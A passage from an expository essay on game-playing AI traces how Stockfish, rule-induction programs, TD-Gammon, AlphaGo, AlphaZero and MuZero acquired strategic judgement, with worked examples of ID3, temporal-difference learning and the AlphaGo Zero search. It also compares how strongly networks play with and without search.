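This is a fair test of the two evaluations, but not of learning without rules. The network's designers trained it on millions of positions, each with a score from a search of moderate depth. At first, most of those scores came from Stockfish itself, using the hand-written evaluation. The network learned to predict, without searching, the score that the written rules would give after several moves of look-ahead, and this made it better than the rules alone. Later networks depended much less on the written rules. Stockfish 14 used training data from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source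 program that follows AlphaZero's design and learned from its own games.

Stockfish kept both its hand-written evaluation and its neural network for three years. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020), a contributor restricted the network to positions with roughly equal material on the day it was added, to save time. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, came out in September 2020. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reports that it was about 130 Elo points stronger than its predecessor, but that figure includes other improvements.

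By 2023 Stockfish used its hand-written evaluation only when one side was so far ahead in material that speed mattered more than accuracy. The developers then removed it altogether. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023) gives the change a timestamp of 11 July 2023, and Stockfish 16.1, in early 2024, was the first release without the old code. In Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, the developers explain that the code made up about a quarter of the program and was "probably the best of its class", but that removing it weakened the program by only about two Elo points in three tests of 100,000 games each. They had also hoped to use the written knowledge as extra input to the network or the search, but had not succeeded.

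The project's wiki, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, puts the hand-written evaluation about 250 Elo points below the network that eventually replaced it. At that difference, the weaker side would score about 19%. But this is no longer a clean comparison, because the developers had stopped improving the hand-written code, redesigned the network and its training, and tuned the search to work with it. In the thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one user of a chess programming forum reported that Stockfish 16 with its network switched off was 30 to 40 points stronger than the last version from before the network. If this informal test is right, three years of work on the rest of the program added fairly little to its strength with the old evaluation. The 93 points from 2020 are still the best measure of what the network itself contributed.

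Developers also continued to put chess knowledge into the program. In Stockfish 18 they gave the network information about which pieces are under threat, and in Stockfish 19 they added information about pairs of pawns. The developers choose what information the network receives, and training determines how much each piece of information matters. This supports the objection that designers bring in knowledge by another route, though they bring in much less than a rule for judging positions.

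The comparison is also evidence against the idea that a short rule could match the network. Years of testing produced a written evaluation too long for a player to use during a game, and it still did worse than the network. The developers may have missed something, since they kept only rules that a computer could apply in a tiny fraction of a second, but they tried very hard and measured the results.

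The network also shows that a rule can be too long for a person to learn even when they could calculate it by hand. The first version had about 10.5 million parameters, nearly all of them in a first layer that only requires looking up numbers and adding them. The remaining layers needed about 17,000 multiplications, which a person could do in five hours at one a second, compared with 45 years for AlphaZero's network. Someone could judge a position this way over a weekend, but they would have to look up the values in a book of ten million numbers that they could never learn.

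### Rules that a machine found in examples

So far, the learned judgement has been harder to read than the rules it replaced. Michie thought a machine could instead produce readable rules where experts had failed to. He pointed out that a master craftsman teaches an apprentice mostly through well-chosen examples. If a program could also work out rules from examples, a method called rule induction, nobody would need to interview experts to get them.

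An early success was in diagnosing soybean diseases. Ryszard Michalski and his colleagues at the University of Illinois worked with Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist, to write rules for diagnosing 19 of them. They also gave a program 307 diagnosed cases, each with 35 observations about the plant, and let it find its own rules. According to Michie, Jacobsen's rules were right in 83% of 376 new cases, while the program's rules got only one case wrong. Jacobsen improved his to 93%, then gave up and adopted the program's rules for his own reference. The expert's difficulty was clearly temporary, because there were rules he could read and use that he had not found himself.

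Ross Quinlan's program ID3 used a similar approach in chess. It produces a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. To choose a question, ID3 measures how uncertain the answer is in a set of examples. If a proportion *p* of the positions are lost, the uncertainty in bits is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

With eight positions, half of them lost, the uncertainty *H* is 1. Suppose one question splits them into two groups of four, with three lost positions in one group and one in the other. *H* is then 0.81 in each group, so the question reduces it by 0.19. A question that separates the lost positions perfectly reduces *H* by 1, so ID3 would choose it. ID3 then repeats the process within each group. When the tree is finished, ID3 tests it on further examples, adds some of the ones the tree gets wrong to the training set, and builds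 a new tree from scratch.

Quinlan compared a hand-written program with a learned one on chess endings with a king and rook against a king and knight. The task was to decide whether the side with the rook had a move that would let it capture the knight or give checkmate, whatever the reply. Masters sometimes needed half a minute to decide, and occasionally made mistakes. Quinlan spent months writing his program. He then gave the learning program ID3 715 examples, described by 49 features he had chosen. In 34 seconds it produced a decision tree that was as accurate as his program and ran five times as fast.

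A chess master could make no sense of the decision tree ID3 produced, even though it contained only 84 tests and would fit on a couple of pages. The main obstacle was the order of the tests. ID3 had chosen the order that best separated the examples, and it did not correspond to any idea a chess player would recognise. A learning program won't necessarily produce clear rules unless someone designs it to.

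Shapiro, a student of Michie's, studied endings in which White has a king and a pawn one step from becoming a queen, Black has a king and rook, and White is to move. There are 209,718 such positions, and the chess masters he consulted believed that nobody could write a complete rule for which ones White wins. Shapiro divided the problem into nine smaller ones with help from Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion. For each, a person supplied the relevant features and examples, and a version of ID3 found the rule.

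One of the nine rules covers whether Black can gain control of the square where the pawn would become a queen, while White is escaping from check. Black can do this if his king is not in the way of his rook and at least one of four conditions holds, such as White's king having too many squares to guard at once. A player can follow this rule, although recognising each condition takes some skill.

After ten weeks, the rules were wrong about only 15 of the 209,718 positions. Shapiro then checked the rules against a complete table of the correct results and fixed the remaining mistakes in under two hours. The masters had been wrong to think that nobody could write such rules.

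Michie called such results "superarticulacy", meaning a machine can state what the experts who taught it could not. The machine deserves slightly less credit than the name suggests, because Shapiro and Kopec decided which ideas the rules would use and how to divide up the problem. These choices mattered a great deal. When Shapiro trained ordinary ID3 without dividing the problem, using the same 61 examples that had been enough for the nine small rules, its trees classified only about 72% of positions correctly. A guess based on how often White wins would have been correct about 62% of the time.

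Michie's group also tried to have the machine invent its own concepts. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) describes a program called CIGOL that was learning which positions with two kings and a rook are illegal. After two examples in which the kings stood too close together, it proposed a new relation between the rows they were on, labelled it "p39", and asked the user for a better name. The user called it "adjacent". This is an attractive way to get readable rules, but any chess beginner already has this concept.

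Rule induction provides the best evidence in this section that a rule can be written down even when experts cannot state it. Experts said they could not state a rule, sometimes that nobody could, and induction then produced a readable one. But the soybean rules relied on only 35 observations, and Shapiro's endings had only four pieces on the board, with the pawn always on the same square. It is much less clear that the method would work for a full game of chess, let alone Go.

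### Two bishops against a knight

Adding one more piece caused serious difficulty. Chess players had believed since the 19th century that a king and knight could often draw against a king and two bishops by setting up a defensive position near a corner. Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling had published this defence in 1851. In 1983 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs computed the result of every position with these five pieces, working backwards from the finished positions. His results showed that the bishops win against this defence too, though it can take dozens of moves.

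The copy of Thompson's table in Michie's institute had about 121 million entries, including some for illegal positions. Reading them aloud at one a second would take almost four years. A person who could consult the table during a game would play the ending perfectly without needing to understand it.

John Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie call the world's foremost endgame scholar, tried to learn the ending from the table. He studied its play at length and divided one of the longest wins into five phases. *EG*, the magazine he edited, published his detailed descriptions of how to win. When Michie's group tested him, he had what they describe as partial mastery but could not play the whole ending correctly.

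His results suggest that the length of a rule depends a good deal on what the rule is for. "White wins" is a very short rule for judging these positions, and it is nearly always right as long as White is not about to lose a bishop. Saying which move wins is harder. Roycroft's phases give a player rough aims but leave many individual moves unexplained, and a few inaccurate moves can undo a lot of progress. A short set of instructions captures part of the skill, but a full set might be far too long to learn.

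Roycroft did not prove that no short set of instructions for perfect play exists. He was one person, and he worked without the software Michie hoped to build for extracting principles from such tables. There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest description of a table, so repeated failure to find a short one can make it seem unlikely that one exists but cannot rule it out.

Michie's group next studied queen against two bishops, an ending they expected to be even harder. They sent thirteen grandmasters a winning line of 71 moves from Thompson's table and asked them to divide it into phases and describe what was happening. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to make their comments public. The researchers thought the grandmasters were awed by the problem, though some may just have been busy.

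## How self-play and tree search produce strategic judgement

Thompson's endgame tables and the networks that play Go both get their information from the end of the game. Nobody can work backwards from every finished position on a full board, but a program can still play whole games and use the results to correct the scores it gave to earlier positions. It will encounter only a tiny fraction of the possible positions, so it also has to apply what it learned from one position to others like it. A neural network does this because changing a parameter changes its output for many similar positions.

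### Learning a value from results

A game has dozens of moves but only one result, so if Black loses after sixty moves, nobody can tell from the result whether the mistake came at move 10 or move 50. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. One solution is to mark every position in a lost game as bad, since over many thousands of games good positions will turn up in more wins than losses. This works slowly because a player can blunder or have bad luck after reaching an excellent position.

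Temporal-difference learning compares each prediction with the next one instead of waiting for the result. Suppose a network gives White a 70% chance of winning in one backgammon position and 75% in the next, and then White rolls badly, drops to 40% and loses. Learning only from the result would treat all three positions as losses. In its simplest form, temporal-difference learning raises the 70% towards 75% and lowers the 75% towards 40%. The bad roll lowers only the estimate for the position just before it, and better rolls from similar positions in other games will raise that estimate again.

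Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the rule he used for changing a network's parameters after each move:

*w*<sub>t+1</sub> − *w*<sub>t</sub> = α (*Y*<sub>t+1</sub> − *Y*<sub>t</sub>) Σ<sub>k=1…t</sub> λ<sup>t−k</sup> ∇<sub>w</sub>*Y*<sub>k</sub>

Here *w* stands for the parameters, *Y*<sub>t</sub> is the prediction at move *t*, and α is a small number that controls the size of the correction. The term ∇<sub>w</sub>*Y*<sub>k</sub> measures how much the prediction for position *k* would change if each parameter changed slightly, so it determines which parameters to shift and in which direction. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly a correction applies to earlier predictions. If λ is 0.7, a correction applies in full to the latest prediction, at 70% strength to the one before, and at 49% to the one before that.

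At the end of the game, the actual result replaces *Y*<sub>t+1</sub>. Without this step, a network that gave every position the same score would never be corrected, because there would be no differences between its successive scores.

Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, used this rule to train TD-Gammon, a backgammon program. In backgammon, two players roll two dice to race their checkers around a track in opposite directions. If a player leaves a checker alone on a point, the opponent can land there and send it back to the start. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so there are around 400 continuations at every turn. A program therefore cannot search far ahead and has to rely on judging positions.

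TD-Gammon played both sides of each game. Its network scored the position after each legal move, and the program played the move with the best score for the side whose turn it was. Because the network's parameters started out random, its early play was random too, and games that take people 50 or 60 moves went on for hundreds or even thousands.

At first Tesauro gave TD-Gammon's network only the number of checkers at each location. After 200,000 games against itself, a network with 40 units in its middle layer played about as well as his earlier program, Neurogammon, which had learned from expert games and used some inputs he had designed by hand to capture expert concepts. He then added those inputs to TD-Gammon to make it stronger, and every version that played against top players had them. TD-Gammon is therefore good evidence that a program can learn strategy without examples of human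 play, but weaker evidence that it can reach the top level of play without human concepts.

The network first learned the part of backgammon strategy that is easy to state. Within a few thousand games it was hitting lone enemy checkers and avoiding leaving its own exposed. A person could write this part down as fixed bonuses and penalties, much like the values of chess pieces, and Tesauro found that this part alone was enough to play better than a typical human beginner. Later the network learned when the bonuses stop applying. For example, the 7 point is valuable while a player still has several checkers to bring home, but a liability once all the other checkers are home. This exception is easy to state, but stating them all is difficult because nearly every bonus in a good evaluation depends on where all the other checkers are.

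TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players in 1991. Version 2.1 trained on 1.5 million games, according to *TD-Gammon* on Kris Yotam's wiki, and lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, analysed dozens of its games and wrote that its "positional judgment is far better than mine". He thought he was better only in technical positions, where a person could calculate the right play. This is one expert's opinion, but he supported it by having a computer play out the difficult decisions many times.

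TD-Gammon also changed how experts open the game. For about thirty years, nearly all of them had played a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", moving a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point and risking a hit to build a strong position quickly. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon played out the alternatives, and the results favoured splitting the two checkers at the far end of the board. A few top players tried this in tournaments and did well, and by 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared. Because the analysis used TD-Gammon to check its own choice of move, the tournament results are better evidence that the choice was right.

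A program can choose good moves without accurately estimating who is winning. The network's scores were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while the difference between a good and a bad move is often smaller than that. Tesauro explains that the positions a player chooses between are very similar, so the network makes nearly the same error on each. If two moves are really worth 0.30 and 0.26 and the network scores them 0.42 and 0.38, it still ranks them correctly.

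The same approach did much worse in chess and Go. Go programs that learned by temporal differences reached only weak amateur level, and NeuroChess, an early chess program of this kind, won 13% of its games against the free program GnuChess, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. One reason Tesauro suggested is that dice keep taking a backgammon program into new positions, while a program without them can settle into a narrow set of games and develop a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Another is that fixed bonuses are a much poorer starting point in Go than in backgammon.

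### AlphaGo and move 37

AlphaGo's policy network learned from 30 million positions on an online Go server to predict strong players' moves (Silver et al., 2016). On positions it had not trained on, its top choice matched the player's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. It still reached 55.7% when the researchers gave it only the stones and the recent moves, without the Go features they had designed, so nearly all of its ability to predict people's moves came from the examples.

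A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. Training made every move the copy had played a little more likely after a win and a little less likely after a loss. This is a crude way to assign credit, since players make bad moves in games they win. Even so, the trained copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

The researchers first trained AlphaGo's value network on complete human games, but it generalised poorly. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network could memorise games instead of learning what made positions good. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on but 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then trained a second network on 30 million positions from self-play, each from a different game. Its errors were almost equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new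 ones, so it was not simply remembering positions it had seen.

AlphaGo combined these networks in a Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network concentrated the search on plausible moves, and the value network scored the positions it reached. AlphaGo also played each of these positions out to the end with a fast, weak policy, and averaged the result with the value network's score. The search worked better with the policy network that imitated people than with the stronger copy. The researchers guessed that this was because people consider a range of promising moves, while the copy had learned to concentrate on one.

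In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, and DeepMind then challenged Lee Sedol. Lee says in *8 years later* that he expected an easy victory. He and AlphaGo played five games in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, and AlphaGo won four.

In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone to limit the opponent's territory. ITPro reports that Lee took about 15 minutes to respond. Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. But Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that about 100 moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. David Silver, who led the research, said at the time that the policy network estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000.

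The figure is a network's prediction, not a count of real games, but it helps explain how AlphaGo found the move. The part of AlphaGo that imitated people would almost never have suggested it, so the search must have chosen it because the positions that followed scored well. AlphaGo could not have worked out the next hundred moves, though Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, calls this foresight. More likely, its value network gave high scores to positions with a stone there because similar positions had led to wins in self-play. A good player's judgement works the same way. One move is still weak evidence that AlphaGo's judgement was better than Lee's, particularly since people called the move brilliant only after AlphaGo had won.

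Lee won the fourth game after his 78th move wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's, and AlphaGo played badly from then on. According to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), the team looked for a bug and found none. A likely explanation is that the policy network also gave this move a very low probability, so the search had hardly examined it.

### The search in AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which, unlike earlier versions of AlphaGo, learned without human games. It started with random parameters and used a single network for both policy and value. It also no longer used a fast policy to play positions out to the end, so all its scores came from the network or from finished games.

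Before each move, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations. For every move *a* in a position *s*, the search stored the network's probability *P*(*s*, *a*), called the prior, the number of simulations that had tried the move, *N*(*s*, *a*), and the average value they had found, *Q*(*s*, *a*). Each simulation had three steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the position on the board, the search follows the move with the highest selection score, does the same in the next position, and continues until it reaches a position it has not evaluated.
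2. **Expansion.** The network evaluates the new position once, which gives a value *v* and the priors for the moves from there.
3. **Backup.** The search goes back along the moves that led there, adds one to each visit count and includes *v* in each average. It changes the sign of *v* at every turn, because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

The selection score is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* *P*(*s*, *a*) √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)),

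where *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to the position so far and *c* is a constant. *Q* favours moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the network considers plausible but the search has not tried much. A move's bonus shrinks as its own visits increase, so the network's first guess matters most at the beginning.

Suppose there are three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The network strongly prefers A, but B is actually better. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every simulation that tries A finds a value of 0.10, every one that tries B finds 0.50, and any that tries C finds −0.20. An untried move has a *Q* of 0, *c* is 1.5, and *N*(*s*) is one plus the visits so far. (The extra one is for the network's own evaluation of the position. Silver and colleagues leave it out, which makes very little difference in a long search.)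 The selection scores before each of the first ten simulations are:

| Simulation | A | B | C | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.050 | 0.375 | 0.075 | A |
| 2 | 0.842 | 0.530 | 0.106 | A |
| 3 | 0.706 | 0.650 | 0.130 | A |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.150 | B |
| 5 | 0.687 | 0.919 | 0.168 | B |
| 6 | 0.743 | 0.806 | 0.184 | B |
| 7 | 0.795 | 0.748 | 0.198 | A |
| 8 | 0.694 | 0.765 | 0.212 | B |
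| 9 | 0.730 | 0.725 | 0.225 | A |
| 10 | 0.653 | 0.737 | 0.237 | B |

The search tries A three times because A has a high prior. By then A's bonus has shrunk and B's has grown, so the search tries B, which turns out to be much better than expected, and keeps returning to it. After ten simulations, A and B have five visits each and C has none.

The visit proportions, written π, become the new target for the policy. A and B therefore both have a target of 0.50, compared with priors of 0.70 for A and 0.25 for B. With the same values, a search of 800 simulations would give B about 91% of the visits and A about 9%. C would get its first visit only after nearly 60 simulations.

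The example also shows that a very low prior can keep the search from trying a good move. With these settings, the search would not try a move with a prior of one in 10,000 until it had run about 11 million simulations. To make this less likely during training, AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the priors for the current position, giving the noise a weight of one quarter. For the first 30 moves of each game, it also chose each move at random, with probability proportional to the move's visits, so that it played a variety of games. Tesauro had expected games without dice to need some such source of randomness.

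### Training on the search and the result

AlphaGo Zero played complete games against itself in this way and saved three things for each position: the position, the visit proportions π, and the final result *z*, which was +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training then changed the parameters θ to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ<sub>a</sub> π<sub>a</sub> log *p*<sub>a</sub> + κ‖θ‖².

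Training to reduce the term (*z* − *v*)² moves the value towards the result. When the network gives a position a value of 0.2, this term is 0.64 if the player wins and 1.44 if the player loses. A single result is weak evidence about a position, but the network trains on many similar ones. If players win 60% of them and lose the rest, the average of the term is smallest when *v* is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is their average result.

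The middle term pulls the policy towards the visit proportions. In the example, the network's original policy gives −(0.5 log 0.70 + 0.5 log 0.25), or about 0.87. If the policy matched the target exactly, the term would fall to its minimum of 0.69. The last term, with a small constant κ, discourages very large parameters, which helps prevent the network from memorising its games.

The program repeated this cycle many times. In each cycle, it played 25,000 games with its best network and trained on positions from the latest 500,000 games. A new network replaced the best one only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match against it. The next searches then started with better priors and values, so they produced better moves, which became the next training targets.

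### Why search gives a better target

A network can improve by learning from a search that uses the same network, partly because the search evaluates the positions that follow each candidate move, while the policy has to choose a move from the current position. If a move leads to the capture of a large group of stones three moves later, the network may not predict this in advance, but it can easily score a position in which the stones are gone. Training then makes the network more likely to suggest that move in similar positions, so the next search can start from there and look further ahead.

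The search also adds information that did not come from the network. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the program scores it by the rules, so the score is correct however bad the network is. Early in training, the network's values are meaningless for most of the game, but a search near the end can still find a winning move. The network then learns to recognise positions just before a win, and searches from slightly earlier positions can use what it has learned. Knowledge spreads backwards from the end of the game, much as it did in Thompson's tables, although the network's values contain errors.

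*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* offers another explanation, that the search averages many of the network's scores. If some are too high and others too low, the errors tend to cancel. Alpha-beta search, in contrast, looks for the best move for each side, so one badly wrong score can determine the result. But averaging only removes errors that differ between positions. Tesauro found that a network's errors on similar positions are nearly the same, and if the network overrates every position that follows move B, averaging a thousand of them will not help. Training on the search results would then make the network play B even more often. The error may last until the program loses enough games because of it, which may not happen if neither side ever plays the refutation.

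The search is not guaranteed to improve on the network's guess, but Silver and colleagues report that it usually produces much stronger moves. *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about rebuilding AlphaGo, compares the search with the earlier method of reinforcing every move in a won game. With that method, it takes many games to work out which moves deserved credit, while the search usually provides a better choice at each move. The host calls these choices "strictly better", which is too strong, but he is right that the search avoids much of the credit assignment problem.

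### From AlphaGo Zero to MuZero

The first run of AlphaGo Zero took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. The second run used a larger network and took 40 days and 29 million games. AlphaGo Zero then played AlphaGo Master, which used the same method but started from human games and had hand-designed features. Master had won 60 online games against leading professionals without a loss, but AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11.

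Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict moves from human games. It was stronger than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, so AlphaGo Zero's greater strength did not come from imitating experts more closely. This is one of the clearest results on whether machines can go beyond what people could teach them.

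AlphaGo Zero's development resembled a human player's in some ways. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, like a beginner. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of influence, territory and keeping groups alive. It also rediscovered *joseki*, the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners, and later chose some variations that professionals did not know over familiar ones.

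AlphaGo Zero learned about ladders surprisingly late in its training. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the outcome can depend on a single stone far away. Human beginners learn ladders early because they take a minute to explain and involve only one forced sequence of moves. They may have been hard for the network to learn because its layers combine information from neighbouring points, so a distant stone affects the result only after many layers. How easily people can state a pattern therefore seems to be a poor guide to how easily a network can learn it.

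AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go. Since chess games can end in a draw, *z* could also be 0, and the program updated a single network continually instead of waiting for a new one to win a match. In chess it trained for nine hours on 44 million games. It used 5,000 specialised chips to generate those games, which would have taken one chip about five years. AlphaZero then won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72. It beat Elmo, a champion shogi program, by 90 games to 8 with 2 draws, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 to 40.

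Chess programmers reasonably complained that the conditions of AlphaZero's earlier match were unfair to Stockfish, which had little memory and a fixed minute for every move. For the version of the paper published in *Science* in 2018, DeepMind ran a larger match under better conditions, and AlphaZero still won, with 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games. Plaat credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong.

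MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, no longer needed the rules to look ahead. One part of its network turned the current position into a list of numbers, and another predicted how a move would change that list. The search followed these predicted lists instead of real positions. Training required only that the lists give accurate predictions of the policy, the value and any points scored along the way, not that they describe the board. For each board game, DeepMind trained MuZero on a million batches of 2,048 positions, with about 1,000 chips generating the games. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a record across 57 Atari video games.

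### What people still supplied

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes AlphaGo Zero as showing that none of AlphaGo's human data was necessary. This is true of examples of human play, but people still supplied other things:

| Program | Human games | Hand-designed features | Rules used to look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon, later versions | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
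| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | Yes |
| AlphaZero | No | No | Yes |
| MuZero | No | No | No, learned |

In each case, people also decided how to encode the board. AlphaGo Zero's input was 19-by-19 grids marking the stones of each colour over the last eight positions. For chess, AlphaZero had a grid for each type of piece and further inputs for castling, repeated positions and the number of moves without progress, all of which are needed to apply the rules. MuZero still needed an encoding of the real position, and the researchers supplied the legal moves for that position but not for the hypothetical positions it searched.

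AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change who is winning, so each position could serve as eight training examples. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry because chess lacks it.

AlphaGo Zero's researchers deliberately left out some useful knowledge. Earlier Go programs had a rule against filling in their own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones from being captured, because doing so is almost always a terrible mistake. AlphaGo Zero had no such rule and had to learn to avoid the mistake from its losses.

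People also supplied the win condition. Human Go players usually stop when they agree which groups are dead, which requires judgement. Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo as a sabbatical project, compares this agreement on the podcast to two value functions reaching a consensus. Self-play could not depend on this judgement, so AlphaGo Zero used Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone still on the board as alive and let a computer calculate the score mechanically. Under these rules, a player has to capture a dead group to get the points for it.

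The design of the network may be the most important human contribution. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same games, a newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value in one network added around 600 more. Together, these gains far exceed the 327 points that separated AlphaGo Zero from AlphaGo Master. But the new layers came from research on image recognition and were not designed to express anything about Go. The same basic design also worked in chess, although it suits chess less well. The importance of the design partly supports the objection that designers bring in knowledge by another route, but that knowledge was mostly about how to train networks, not how to play.

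### How the method looks in 2026

Ten years later, the method is much cheaper. Jang says that KataGo cut the computing power needed to train a strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40, and that what once took DeepMind a team of researchers and millions of dollars now costs a few thousand dollars in rented computing. Part of KataGo's gain in efficiency came from knowledge of Go. Its developer, David Wu, gave the network information such as the status of ladders, and trained it to predict who would own each point on the board at the end of the game. Human knowledge still seems to help programs learn faster, even if they can become superhuman without it.

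Hassabis presents AlphaGo as the start of a line of work that led beyond games. He says its most direct descendant is AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning and search to prove mathematical statements. A computer can check a formal proof, much as it can score a finished game. He also considers finding a new Go strategy, as AlphaGo did with move 37, less creative than inventing a game as deep as Go. He heads the company that built AlphaGo and has an interest in its legacy, but his claim about its most famous move is fairly modest.

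Jang is still most puzzled that a network with around ten layers can stand in for a simulation that goes so deep into the game tree. Training explains how the results of many searches get into the network's parameters, but not why so few layers are enough to hold them.

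## Whether the strength is judgement or calculation

The network that puzzles Jang normally plays with the help of a search, and a sceptic about the third premise can attribute its strength to that search. A computer fast enough to search the whole game tree would play perfectly without any strategic knowledge, and Deep Blue was a small step in that direction.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero won while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions, so it must have chosen them better, scored them better, or both. In Go, there are about 62,500 ways for the two sides to play one move each, and AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations could cover less than 3% of them. These figures show that the search depends on the network, but not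 how good the network's judgement is without search. Researchers test that by switching off the search and measuring how well the program still plays.

### Switching off the search

A program without search can play the move to which its policy gives the highest probability, which takes one run of the network. Or it can run the network on every position that a legal move would produce and play the move that leads to the position with the best value. This second method still involves a little search, because it looks one move ahead.

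In tests by its researchers, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds a move, while its network's policy alone, without search, had 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though nobody can check a prediction that extreme. The network was rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which did use search, and 684 points below the version that beat Lee Sedol. Without search, then, AlphaGo Zero was probably around professional level but not superhuman.

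Chess programs also lose a great deal of strength without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero with and without search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports the same comparison for a program trained on a small budget, and *CHSM8* (2026) reports it for ChessLFM, a recent network. Only the AlphaZero and Leela ratings can be compared with each other, because they come from the same tournament.

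| Program | Policy only | Value only | With search | Amount of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | – | 5,185 | 5 seconds a move |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 | 400 simulations |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 | 400 simulations |
| Small-budget program, 2026 | 1,658 | – | 3,251 | 100,000 searches |
| ChessLFM | 1,687 | – | 2,001 | 3 moves deep |

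Much of the strength depends on search, as the sceptic says, but the gain from search does not measure how much of the strength is calculation, because the search uses the network's judgement at every step. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* also describes a much smaller network trained to imitate the full one. With 100,000 searches a move, the small network rated 2,873, while the full network rated about 3,114 with only 10,000, so ten times as many searches did not make up for the weaker judgement. (The small network runs faster, so a comparison with equal time would favour it more.) Extra search also brought smaller and smaller gains, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points to the full network's rating.

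The test probably understates a network's judgement, too. Designers usually train these networks to guide a search, which catches simple blunders, so the networks don't have to learn to avoid them on their own. A fairer test would use a network built to play alone.

### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a chess program in 2024. They took about 530 million different positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. For every legal move in each position, the chess engine Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion examples and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. The largest version had 270 million parameters in 16 layers. To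 play, the program uses the network to estimate the chance of winning with each legal move and chooses the move with the highest estimate.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2,895, which the researchers describe as grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. It could not have done this from memory, since fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

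Against other programs on Lichess, its rating was 2,299, compared with 2,713 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data. The researchers suggest several reasons: people resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network's input is also only the current position, so it cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. When many moves win, it gives them nearly the same score and may switch between plans without finishing the game. To prevent this, the researchers had Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves once all five seemed certain to win. The grandmaster rating therefore reflects a little help from search, though only in games that the network had practically won.

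Later networks needed less computation to play about as well. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a network of similar size on Leela's self-play games and designed it around the geometry of the chessboard. Running once per move, the network reached a rating of 2,347, slightly above DeepMind's 2,299, with about a thirtieth of the computation. DeepMind's models are still among the strongest that play without search. When *CHSM8* compared several such networks in October 2026, DeepMind's had the highest ratings, up to 2,584 against Stockfish.

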